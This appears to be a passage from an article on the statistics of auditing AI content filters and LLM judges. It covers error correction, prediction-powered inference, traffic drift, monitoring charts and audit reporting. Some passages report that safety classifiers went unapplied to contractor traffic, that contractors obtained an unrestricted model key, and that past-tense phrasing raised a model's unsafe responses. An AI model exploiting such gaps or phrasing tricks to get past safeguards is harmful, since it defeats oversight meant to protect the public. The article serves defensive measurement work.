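Rogan and Gladen published the oldest of these methods in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let π be the prevalence, *p* the share of outputs that the filter flags, *r* its sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The flagged outputs consist of violations that the filter caught and acceptable outputs that it flagged by mistake:

*p* = π × *r* + (1 − π) × *f*

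Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, the true prevalence.

The formula works here because it uses the exact error rates. If the operator had estimated the false-positive rate at 0.9%, the answer would be 0.21%, more than twice the true figure. An estimate of 1.1% would give a negative prevalence. The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in one of them is large compared with the difference. The sensitivity matters much less: with *r* at 80% instead of 90%, the estimated prevalence rises only to 0.11%.

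An error in the prevalence estimate also distorts the filter's apparent sensitivity. The filter caught violations amounting to 0.09% of all outputs. If the operator believes 0.21% of outputs are violations, the filter seems to catch only 42% of them.

To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers need to label 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² acceptable outputs, or about 38,000. Even then, the estimated prevalence could be anywhere between zero and about 0.21%. If reviewers instead ignored the filter and counted the violations in the same number of randomly chosen outputs, they would know the prevalence to within about 0.03 points.

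Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected estimate. If the filter has judged *n* outputs and reviewers have labeled *m*₀ acceptable and *m*₁ violating ones, the variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²

With a million verdicts, 3,000 labeled acceptable outputs and 100 labeled violating ones, the middle term accounts for more than 99% of the variance. The standard error is 0.20 percentage points, twice the prevalence, and running the filter on more outputs would hardly reduce it.

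Negative estimates are common enough that researchers routinely set them to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar pairs among comments by different reviewers of scientific papers. In a test, the classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. But a rate based on three errors is very uncertain (its 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.1% to 9.0%), so an estimate of zero may only mean that the test happened to include more errors than usual.

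The researchers allowed for this by bootstrapping. They repeated the calculation on thousands of simulated samples, each time redrawing the classifier's error rates at random around the measured values. Bootstrapping fails if a test finds no false positives, because every simulated test will then find none either. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each set of human labels before calculating the interval.

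When a filter with low sensitivity flags nothing, the corrected estimate of prevalence is zero or negative, but the outputs may still contain many defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in AI agents' conversations and flagged nothing in one test. If a judge with 20% sensitivity and no false positives flags none of 300 outputs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the flagged share. Dividing by the sensitivity raises the limit on prevalence to 5%.

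### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged share without estimating sensitivity or the false-positive rate separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For each output *i*, let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if people label it violating and 0 otherwise, and let *F*ᵢ be 1 if the filter flags it and 0 otherwise. Since *Y*ᵢ always equals *F*ᵢ + (*Y*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ), the same is true of the averages:

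prevalence = average of *F* + average of (*Y* − *F*)

The operator knows the first average exactly, because the filter has judged every output. Reviewers estimate the second from a random sample of *m* outputs:

estimate = *p* + (1/*m*) × Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ)

Each correct verdict adds 0 to the sum, each false positive subtracts 1 and each miss adds 1. (If some outputs had a better chance of being sampled, the differences need inverse-probability weights.)

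A random sample of 3,000 outputs from the example would contain, on average, about 30 false positives and 0.3 misses. The average difference is −0.989%, and 1.089% − 0.989% gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, however accurate the filter is.

An estimate from any single sample can be far off, though. A sample might easily contain 24 or 36 false positives instead of 30. With no misses, 24 false positives would give an estimate of 0.29%, and 36 would give −0.11%. Reviewers who only counted violations in the same sample would expect to find three. Finding one would give an estimate of 0.03%, and finding five would give 0.17%.

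A single yes-or-no human label has variance π(1 − π), or about 0.001. The variance of the difference between a filter verdict and the human label is almost equal to the share of verdicts that are wrong. The filter makes 9,990 false positives and 100 misses in a million verdicts, so this variance is about 0.01, ten times as large. With 3,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of violations is about 1,830 for PPI and 576 for human labels alone. In general, plain PPI helps only if the filter makes fewer errors than there are violations.

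Outside content filtering, too, plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) can be less accurate than using human responses alone. In a test with few human responses in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), plain PPI had a mean error of 0.184, compared with 0.151 for the human responses alone.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that PPI also requires the filter's verdicts to be independent of the reviewed sample. If an operator used the reviewed outputs to train the filter or choose its threshold, the filter will probably make fewer errors on them than on other traffic, which would make the correction too small.

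### Giving the filter less weight

The tuned version, PPI++, lets the operator decide how much the filter's verdicts should count. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a weight λ:

estimate = average of *Y* in the sample + λ × (*p* − flagged share in the sample)

With λ = 0, this is the estimate from human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. When the filter has judged far more outputs than people have, the variance is lowest at

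λ = covariance of *Y* and *F* / variance of *F*

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no verdicts λ is the filter's precision (the probability that a flagged output is violating) minus its elusion rate (the probability that a passed output is violating). In the example, λ is 8.26% − 0.01%, or about 0.083.

This low weight makes sense because only one flag in twelve is correct. Suppose a random sample of 3,000 outputs happens to contain 39 flagged outputs when about 33 are expected. The six extra flagged outputs probably add about half a violation to the sample, so PPI++ lowers the estimate by that much, while plain PPI would subtract six violations.

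The tuned version reduces the variance by the square of the correlation between human labels and filter verdicts:

π(1 − π)(*r* − *f*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In the example, the variance falls by only about 7%, as if reviewers had labeled 3,240 outputs instead of 3,000. Using the same verdicts to divide outputs into strata before sampling helps much more, cutting the variance to about a sixth.

The table compares the three methods at other prevalences for the same filter. Each value is a method's variance divided by the variance from human labels alone, calculated with the formulas of Chen and colleagues and assuming a very large number of filter verdicts. A value below 1 means that the filter helps.

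| Prevalence | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.6 | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 1.36 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

At a prevalence of 10%, one human label used with any of the three methods gives as much information as at least four without them. Gains can also be large at a low prevalence if the filter rarely flags acceptable outputs. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% instead of 1%, PPI++ would reduce the variance by 58% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

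In the original PPI experiments, the predictions were accurate and the outcomes were common. PPI needed 189 labeled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 for the usual method. The reduction was smaller in a study of health insurance, from 6,653 labels to 5,569.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that PPI++ with the best λ is never worse than human labels alone, but the proof assumes large samples. About 5% of random samples of 3,000 outputs from the example contain no violations. In those samples, the estimated λ and prevalence are both zero, and the standard interval has zero width. An operator who finds so few violations should use an exact interval based on the human labels.

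### What the papers on judges found

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on a simulated judge that graded answers as correct or incorrect. The judge accepted 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect ones. They varied the true share of correct answers from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, with 10,000 runs at each setting. In each run, the judge graded 1,000 answers and people labeled another 200. The 95% interval based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true share, except in a few settings where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected interval contained it in about 95% of runs at every setting.

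They then used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and people's votes were the reference labels. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

An interval can be reliable without saving any human work, so Lee and colleagues also asked when the correction beats human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, with accuracy *q*, the true share has to lie within this distance of 50%:

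√(1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²))

No share qualifies unless the accuracy *q* is at least about 85%. At 99% accuracy, the share must be between 1% and 99%, and a share of 0.1% would require an accuracy of about 99.9%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although the strongest, including Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

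Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++. They prove that in large samples Rogan–Gladen has higher variance than plain PPI for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ with the best λ achieves the lowest possible variance. In their simulations, the judges were right 60% to 80% of the time and people labeled 1% to 10% of 2,000 items. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. For the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

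Their own test on Chatbot Arena used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The table shows results for 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Mean width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
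| PPI | Somewhat more than 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide excludes almost nothing. Rogan–Gladen does badly here because the formula divides by *r* − *f*, which was only 0.14 for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. Dividing by 0.14 makes any error in the numerator about seven times as large. PPI++ did not save any labeling either. Each split had 41 to 49 human labels, and with that many labels and no judge, the textbook formula gives a 90% interval about 0.25 wide.

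The two papers differ less on the statistics than on which risk matters more. Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan–Gladen can have higher variance, but choose it because it can stay accurate when prevalence changes. Chen and colleagues assume that the human-labeled items are a random sample of the ones being measured, and leave changes in traffic to future work. Neither simulation tests a prevalence above zero but below 5%, where most output filters operate.

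Some operators only need to show that violations are below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit α on the true rate into a limit on the flagged share, *f* + (*r* − *f*) × α. To show that prevalence in the example is below 0.2%, the flagged share has to be below 1.178%, by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the filter's error rates. In large samples, this test is more likely to succeed than one based on human labels alone if and only if

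(*r* − *f*)² > [α² *r*(1 − *r*)/π + (1 − α)² *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − π)] / (π(1 − π))

For the example, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is about 10, so the operator should use the human labels alone.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and a language model's answers to safety questions. It outperformed using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but PPI methods usually did better than both. A version that knew the judge's exact error rates did best, so much of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating those rates. The proof limits false certification only up to an extra error, which shrinks only as people label more items of each kind, although Feng and colleagues describe the limit as guaranteed. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures.

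### When the traffic changes

Reviewers' labels are often older than the traffic an operator wants to measure, so each method assumes that something has stayed the same since the labels were collected. The table extends the million-output example to two possible changes over that time, ignoring sampling error. In the first, prevalence doubles to 0.2%. In the second, prevalence stays at 0.1%, but users more often ask harmless questions that trigger the filter, which raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

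| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate if prevalence doubles to 0.2% | Estimate if only the false-positive rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 0.200% | 0.212% |
| PPI | Average difference between label and verdict | 0.189% | 0.200% |
| PPI++ | Precision and elusion rate | 0.107% | 0.108% |
| Old human labels alone | Prevalence | 0.100% | 0.100% |

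Only Rogan–Gladen estimates the first change exactly. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a simulation where the true share is 50% in the new data and between 25% and 75% in the labeled data. PPI++ almost entirely misses the change because it keeps using the old precision, even though precision rises with prevalence.

In the second case, the Rogan–Gladen estimate doubles although violations have not changed, while the PPI++ estimate is nearly right. The operator can't use the filter's verdicts to tell which case applies, because the flagged share is 1.18% in the first and 1.19% in the second. People have to label a new sample of current traffic. With those labels, every method in the table is right on average, and PPI++ is the better choice because its variance is lowest.

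The assumption behind Rogan–Gladen fails most easily when an operator compares two models and, to halve the labeling, measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge and shared error rates, Rogan–Gladen estimated that Gemma's accuracy was 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points lower.

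The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or *r* − *f*. *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the Rogan–Gladen estimate divides by *J*, a difference in the judge's error rates between models affects the estimate most when the judge is weak.

PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 15 points, but the interval, from 6 to 24, still excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and distrusting shared error rates if the values differ. Similar values are not enough to justify sharing error rates, though. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval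 that excluded zero.

Borrowing labels from another model does not solve the problem for PPI++. Fiedler shows that the PPI++ estimate is then unbiased only if λ equals 1/*J*, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In the example, λ would have to be 1.12 to follow a change in prevalence, whereas the value that minimizes variance is 0.083.

A filter's error rates can also vary within a single model's traffic. For example, an entailment judge may make more errors on long documents, so error rates measured on short ones would give the wrong correction for an assistant that mostly reads long contracts.

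### Estimating errors without a reference label

Latent-class models are meant to estimate prevalence and error rates from automated verdicts alone. They treat the true label as a hidden variable and fit the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the verdicts agree.

Three filters are enough, in principle, to estimate the prevalence and each filter's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which are seven unknowns in total. Each filter can flag or pass an output, so there are eight possible combinations of verdicts. Their shares must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns. Two filters give only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so many different answers fit the data equally well.

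The calculation assumes that the filters are better than chance, because the verdicts would fit equally well if "violating" and "acceptable" were swapped. It also assumes that, among violating outputs and among acceptable ones, the filters' errors are independent within each group. Filters often break this second assumption. For example, the two language models in Yang's test missed many of the same actions. A latent-class model tends to treat outputs that every filter passes as acceptable, so it counts shared misses as correct verdicts and underestimates the miss rates.

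Running one model several times on the same output does not solve this. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether 250 answers were correct, ten times each, under three prompts. Only two of the prompts included a reference solution. They compared the results with human labels, which the latent-class model did not use.

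The repeated verdicts were highly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, *N* verdicts provide as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More runs barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

A standard latent-class model treats this consistency as accuracy. Suppose the filter in the running example always gives the same verdict on the same output. After ten runs, it has flagged 10,890 outputs ten times and the rest never. The model would estimate that the filter makes no errors and that all 10,890 outputs are violating.

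The results on real judges were nearly as bad. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, the standard model's 95% interval for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the value calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the total error rate every time, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. (The total here is the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate.)

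Zhang and Martinez therefore added a parameter for the correlation, which raises the number of verdicts needed per item from three to five. Their intervals for prevalence and false acceptance then contained the human-based values in about 90% of cases on the balanced test set, partly because the intervals were very wide, averaging 53 percentage points for the false acceptance rate. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the new model still underestimated the total error rate by about 19 points, and its intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time.

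Weak judges caused the largest errors. The estimated prevalence was off by an average of 2.7 points when Youden's *J* was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when *J* was below 0.2. In seven of the 42 combinations, the judge did no better than chance, so the assumption used to tell which class was the violating one was false.

Human labels help most in these cases. For three combinations with *J* near 0.16, labeling 5% of the answers (five to seven) cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 28.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The researchers chose those answers so that the share of correct ones nearly matched the share in the whole set, which an operator who doesn't know the true labels can't do. They acknowledge that this makes the improvement look larger than a random sample would. About a quarter to a half of the answers in their data were correct, so even a handful of labels included both correct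 and incorrect answers. At a prevalence of 0.1%, seven random labels would almost certainly include no violations.

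## Repeating and publishing audits

A measured error rate holds only until the filter, the model it checks, the users or the policy changes. Companies retrain filters, sometimes without telling anyone, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers in response to how people use its models.

A new model can raise the miss rate of a filter that has not changed. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe images, and the image filter missed a larger share of the remaining violating images than it did in standard mode. Applying the standard-mode miss rate to the 464 violating images from thinking mode would have given an estimate of 59 misses, but the filter missed 107.

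Users can also change how often a model produces violating outputs. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, gave three models 60 harmful requests in English and Hausa, each worded in four ways, and had an automated judge grade the 1,440 responses. The judge marked 60.0% of responses unsafe when the request was in the present tense and 84.4% when it was in the past tense (for example, asking how students cheated in exams five years ago). If more users phrased requests this way, prevalence would rise without any change to the model.

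### A fixed test set and fresh samples

An operator needs two sets of labeled outputs to tell these changes apart. The first is a fixed set, which the filter classifies every week and after every update. The texts and labels stay the same, so different verdicts must come from the filter, its threshold or its instructions. (If the filter is a language model that sometimes contradicts itself, the operator should first run one version several times to see how much its verdicts vary.)

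The operator should compare the old and new versions item by item. Suppose an update raises the number of misses on 1,000 violating items from 100 to 118. If the two versions had classified different sets of 1,000 items, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time. But they classified the same items. The new version missed 30 that the old one had caught, and it caught 12 that the old one had missed. If the versions were equally good on items of this kind, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.8% of the time.

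A fixed audit set works only if developers never use it to train the filter or choose its threshold. When the policy changes, reviewers have to relabel the set, and the operator should score both the old and new filters against the new labels.

The second set is a random sample of flagged and passed outputs, drawn anew each week. If results change on this set but not on the fixed set, the traffic has probably changed. Tracking the share of outputs flagged gives an earlier warning and needs no reviewers, but that share can rise because of either more violations or more false positives.

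One week's sample provides little information about misses. In the million-output example, a sample of 3,000 passed outputs usually contains none. If traffic is the same every week, a year of samples totals 156,000 outputs and about 16 misses, enough to estimate the filter's sensitivity at between roughly 85% and 94%. This estimate is an average for the year, so it could look acceptable even if the filter failed badly for one month.

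### An alarm that allows for repeated testing

An operator who tests for a change every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests keeps the chance for the whole year to about 5%, but then only a very large change in a single week triggers the alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, detects smaller changes by adding them up over time. Suppose reviewers read 1,320 flagged outputs a week. At the example's precision of 8.3%, they expect 109 violations, with a standard deviation of 10. Each week, the operator adds the shortfall below 109 to a running total and subtracts 5 as an allowance for chance. If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero. A total above 50 triggers an alarm.

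| Week | Violations found | Shortfall minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 104 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 91 | 13 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 88 | 16 | 40 |
| 6 | 96 | 8 | 48 |
| 7 | 101 | 3 | 51 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have triggered the stricter weekly test, which requires a shortfall of about 31. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.11%, the expected count falls to 99. The chart takes about 10 weeks on average to detect this change, and the weekly test takes about 56. Each produces a false alarm about once every 20 years.

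Using separate charts for each language and harm category makes false alarms more frequent again. With 80 charts, the operator should expect a false alarm about every 12 weeks. Someone should therefore check the fixed set and have a second reviewer reread the labels behind an alarm before attributing it to the filter.

### Checking that outputs reached the filter

These measurements apply only to outputs that the filter checked. Coverage, the share of outputs that the filter checks, also limits how many violations it can catch. A filter with 90% sensitivity that checks only 80% of violating outputs stops 72% of all violating outputs.

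In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

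The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. An auditor who sampled outputs from the classifiers' logs could not have drawn any of the 133 million exchanges, and the measured error rates would have looked normal.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. This suggests that obvious misuse was rare, but the count leaves out anything Sonnet 5 missed. Human reviewers could not easily rule out such misses, because even if they read 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges and found no violations, there could still be about 133,000 among the 133 million.

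The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is similar gaps elsewhere. If someone boasted of beating the classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that the person had bypassed them rather than fooled them with a prompt. The same disclosure describes contractors who obtained a key that let them talk to Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions. Logs existed in that case, and Anthropic reviewed them.

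Operators can detect such gaps without human labels. For each route, such as the app, the developer interface and contractors' tools, they can compare the number of outputs the model produced with the number of filter verdicts. They can also send every route a daily test phrase that is harmless but that the filter is supposed to block. Exemptions should expire unless someone renews them, so a forgotten setting can't stay in force for eleven months.

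### OpenAI's published audit of an image classifier

Companies rarely publish audits of classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new CSAM classifier, describing how it works and how well it performs. Organizations that let people upload or generate images can apply to use it for free. The classifier is meant for new images, because companies can already find known ones by matching their digital fingerprints.

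The model card has separate sections for offline and online evaluation. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that receives reports of such material. For the online evaluation, it used user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, which would make a flagged image about twice as likely to contain abuse.

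The last two figures are one result, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.9. They also imply that the old tool's precision was at most about 52%, because the number of abusive images it found can't exceed the new tool's total flags. False positives fell by 60% if the old tool's precision was 20%, and by 80% if it was 40%. Neither figure shows how many abusive images both tools missed.

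According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the model card also explains that precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic because abusive images are usually much rarer in real traffic. The online evaluation's precision is therefore the better guide for OpenAI's own service, but another company's uploads may contain a very different share of abusive images.

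Early results from three partners are hard to compare because they measure different things. At fal, which hosts image-generation models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is the precision at a strict threshold. The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is its sensitivity for that material.

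The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. The classifier was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abusive image if it was tagged as Black. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if only 75 images were tagged as Black, the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from about 50% to 72%, below the rate for any other group. An overall detection rate could hide the gap if most test images came from other groups.

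Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could go undetected more often if the test images resemble real cases. They want OpenAI to find the cause and show improvement, and they object that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. But they credit the company for publishing the gap, because other developers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. They think openness about error rates helped reduce racial bias in other kinds of image recognition.

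ROOST, which develops free online-safety tools, also praises the model card for admitting weaker results on images of the youngest children and for noting that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. ROOST is not neutral, because it integrated the classifier into its own review software for the launch, and Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works there. But François and others had already supported such disclosure before the launch, in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, published earlier in 2026. They argued that different designs fail in different ways. Some tools combine a nudity detector with an age estimator instead of learning from real abuse images. These tools can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity, and a buyer who doesn't know the design can't anticipate these misses.

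### Reading a validation table

A published error rate can mislead if it has the wrong denominator. Said and Sani had two experts check 270 of an automated judge's verdicts. They report 234 matches, a precision of 94.4%, a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, and conclude that the judge is rarely too strict and misses one violation in ten. But both error rates appear to be shares of all 270 verdicts, so the 9.6% is not the share of violations the judge missed.

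The two error rates can't both be right as defined. There were 36 disagreements, and 3.7% and 9.6% of the 270 responses are 10 and 26, which add up to 36. Said and Sani therefore appear to have divided both kinds of error by all 270 responses, instead of dividing false positives by the safe responses and misses by the unsafe ones. With 10 false positives, a precision of 94.4% means the judge correctly marked between 167 and 170 responses unsafe. The table uses 167.

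| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The false-positive rate is 10/77, or 13.0%, and the miss rate is 26/193, or 13.5%. The other possible counts give nearly the same rates. With so few responses, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, from 7% to 22% for false positives and from 9% to 19% for misses.

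The wrong denominator does the most harm when someone uses the judge on other traffic. If 5% of responses in that traffic were unsafe, the judge would flag 16.7% of all responses. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the published rates would then estimate the prevalence at 15%, three times the true figure.

The same counts also support Said and Sani's conclusion that their overall result, 64.8% of responses unsafe, is a conservative lower bound. In the checked sample of 270 responses, the judge's misses outnumbered its false positives by 16, or 5.9% of the sample. Adding this difference to the overall result, as prediction-powered inference does, gives 70.7%, with a margin of error of about four points. This assumes that every response had the same chance of being checked. Said and Sani call the sample "random" in one place and "stratified random" in another, and if some strata had a higher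 chance of selection, the counts would need weights.

Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between the two experts, but the counts in the table give the same value for agreement between the judge and the experts. If they mislabeled the judge-expert kappa, readers don't know how consistent the experts' reference labels are. The judge's confidence can't replace that missing measure, since it averaged 0.99 while the experts agreed with only 86.7% of its verdicts.

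Said and Sani also compared the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4o on 150 responses. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's responses safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of the responses from Google's Gemini 3 Pro safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Said and Sani interpret this as favoritism toward a related model. The percentages are consistent with 50 responses per model, so the gap would be four responses. Even if the judges disagreed on only those four, the same judge would be more lenient on all of them by chance one time in eight.

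### Legal duties and what a report should contain

The validation table combines English and Hausa, so readers can't see whether the judge makes more mistakes in one of them. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official EU language. Under Article 15, online services that moderate content must publish a report at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must describe the tools and their exact purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. Small companies are generally exempt. Article 42 adds the breakdown by language and requires a report every six months. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

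The Act gives no formula for the error rate, so a company could report only the share of all verdicts that are wrong, which is 1% in the million-output example, and leave out its precision and miss rate. Services must also report how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints, but people who complain are not a random sample.

These duties may not apply to every output filter. The Act defines content moderation as action against material that users of a service provide. That material clearly includes a generated image that someone posts on a social network, but it may not include an answer that a chatbot shows to one person.

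An outside reader needs more than the Act demands to check an audit. A report should include:

- the versions of the filter and the generating model, the threshold, the policy text and the dates of the sample;
- the number of outputs produced, checked and flagged on each route;
- how the operator drew the sample, with the size of each stratum and each output's chance of selection;
- who labeled the outputs, whether they could see the filter's verdict, how often they agreed before discussion, and how many cases remained contested;
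- all four counts of verdicts against labels, for each stratum, language and harm category, and the denominator of every rate;
- confidence intervals and the method behind them;
- results on the fixed set since the last audit, and every alarm, including false ones;
- anything the operator did not test, as OpenAI did for video.

Auditors sometimes have to withhold the material they test. Said and Sani published their prompts and code but withheld the models' answers, which contain harmful instructions, and possessing the images that OpenAI's classifier is meant to detect is a crime in most countries. A developer can still publish a row for each item with an identifier, the filter's verdict, the human labels and the probability that the item was selected for the audit. Readers could then recalculate every rate, although they would have to trust the labels. Checking the labels requires an outside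 organization with lawful access to the material. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of this kind, and ROOST has started a research project on the accuracy of such classifiers.
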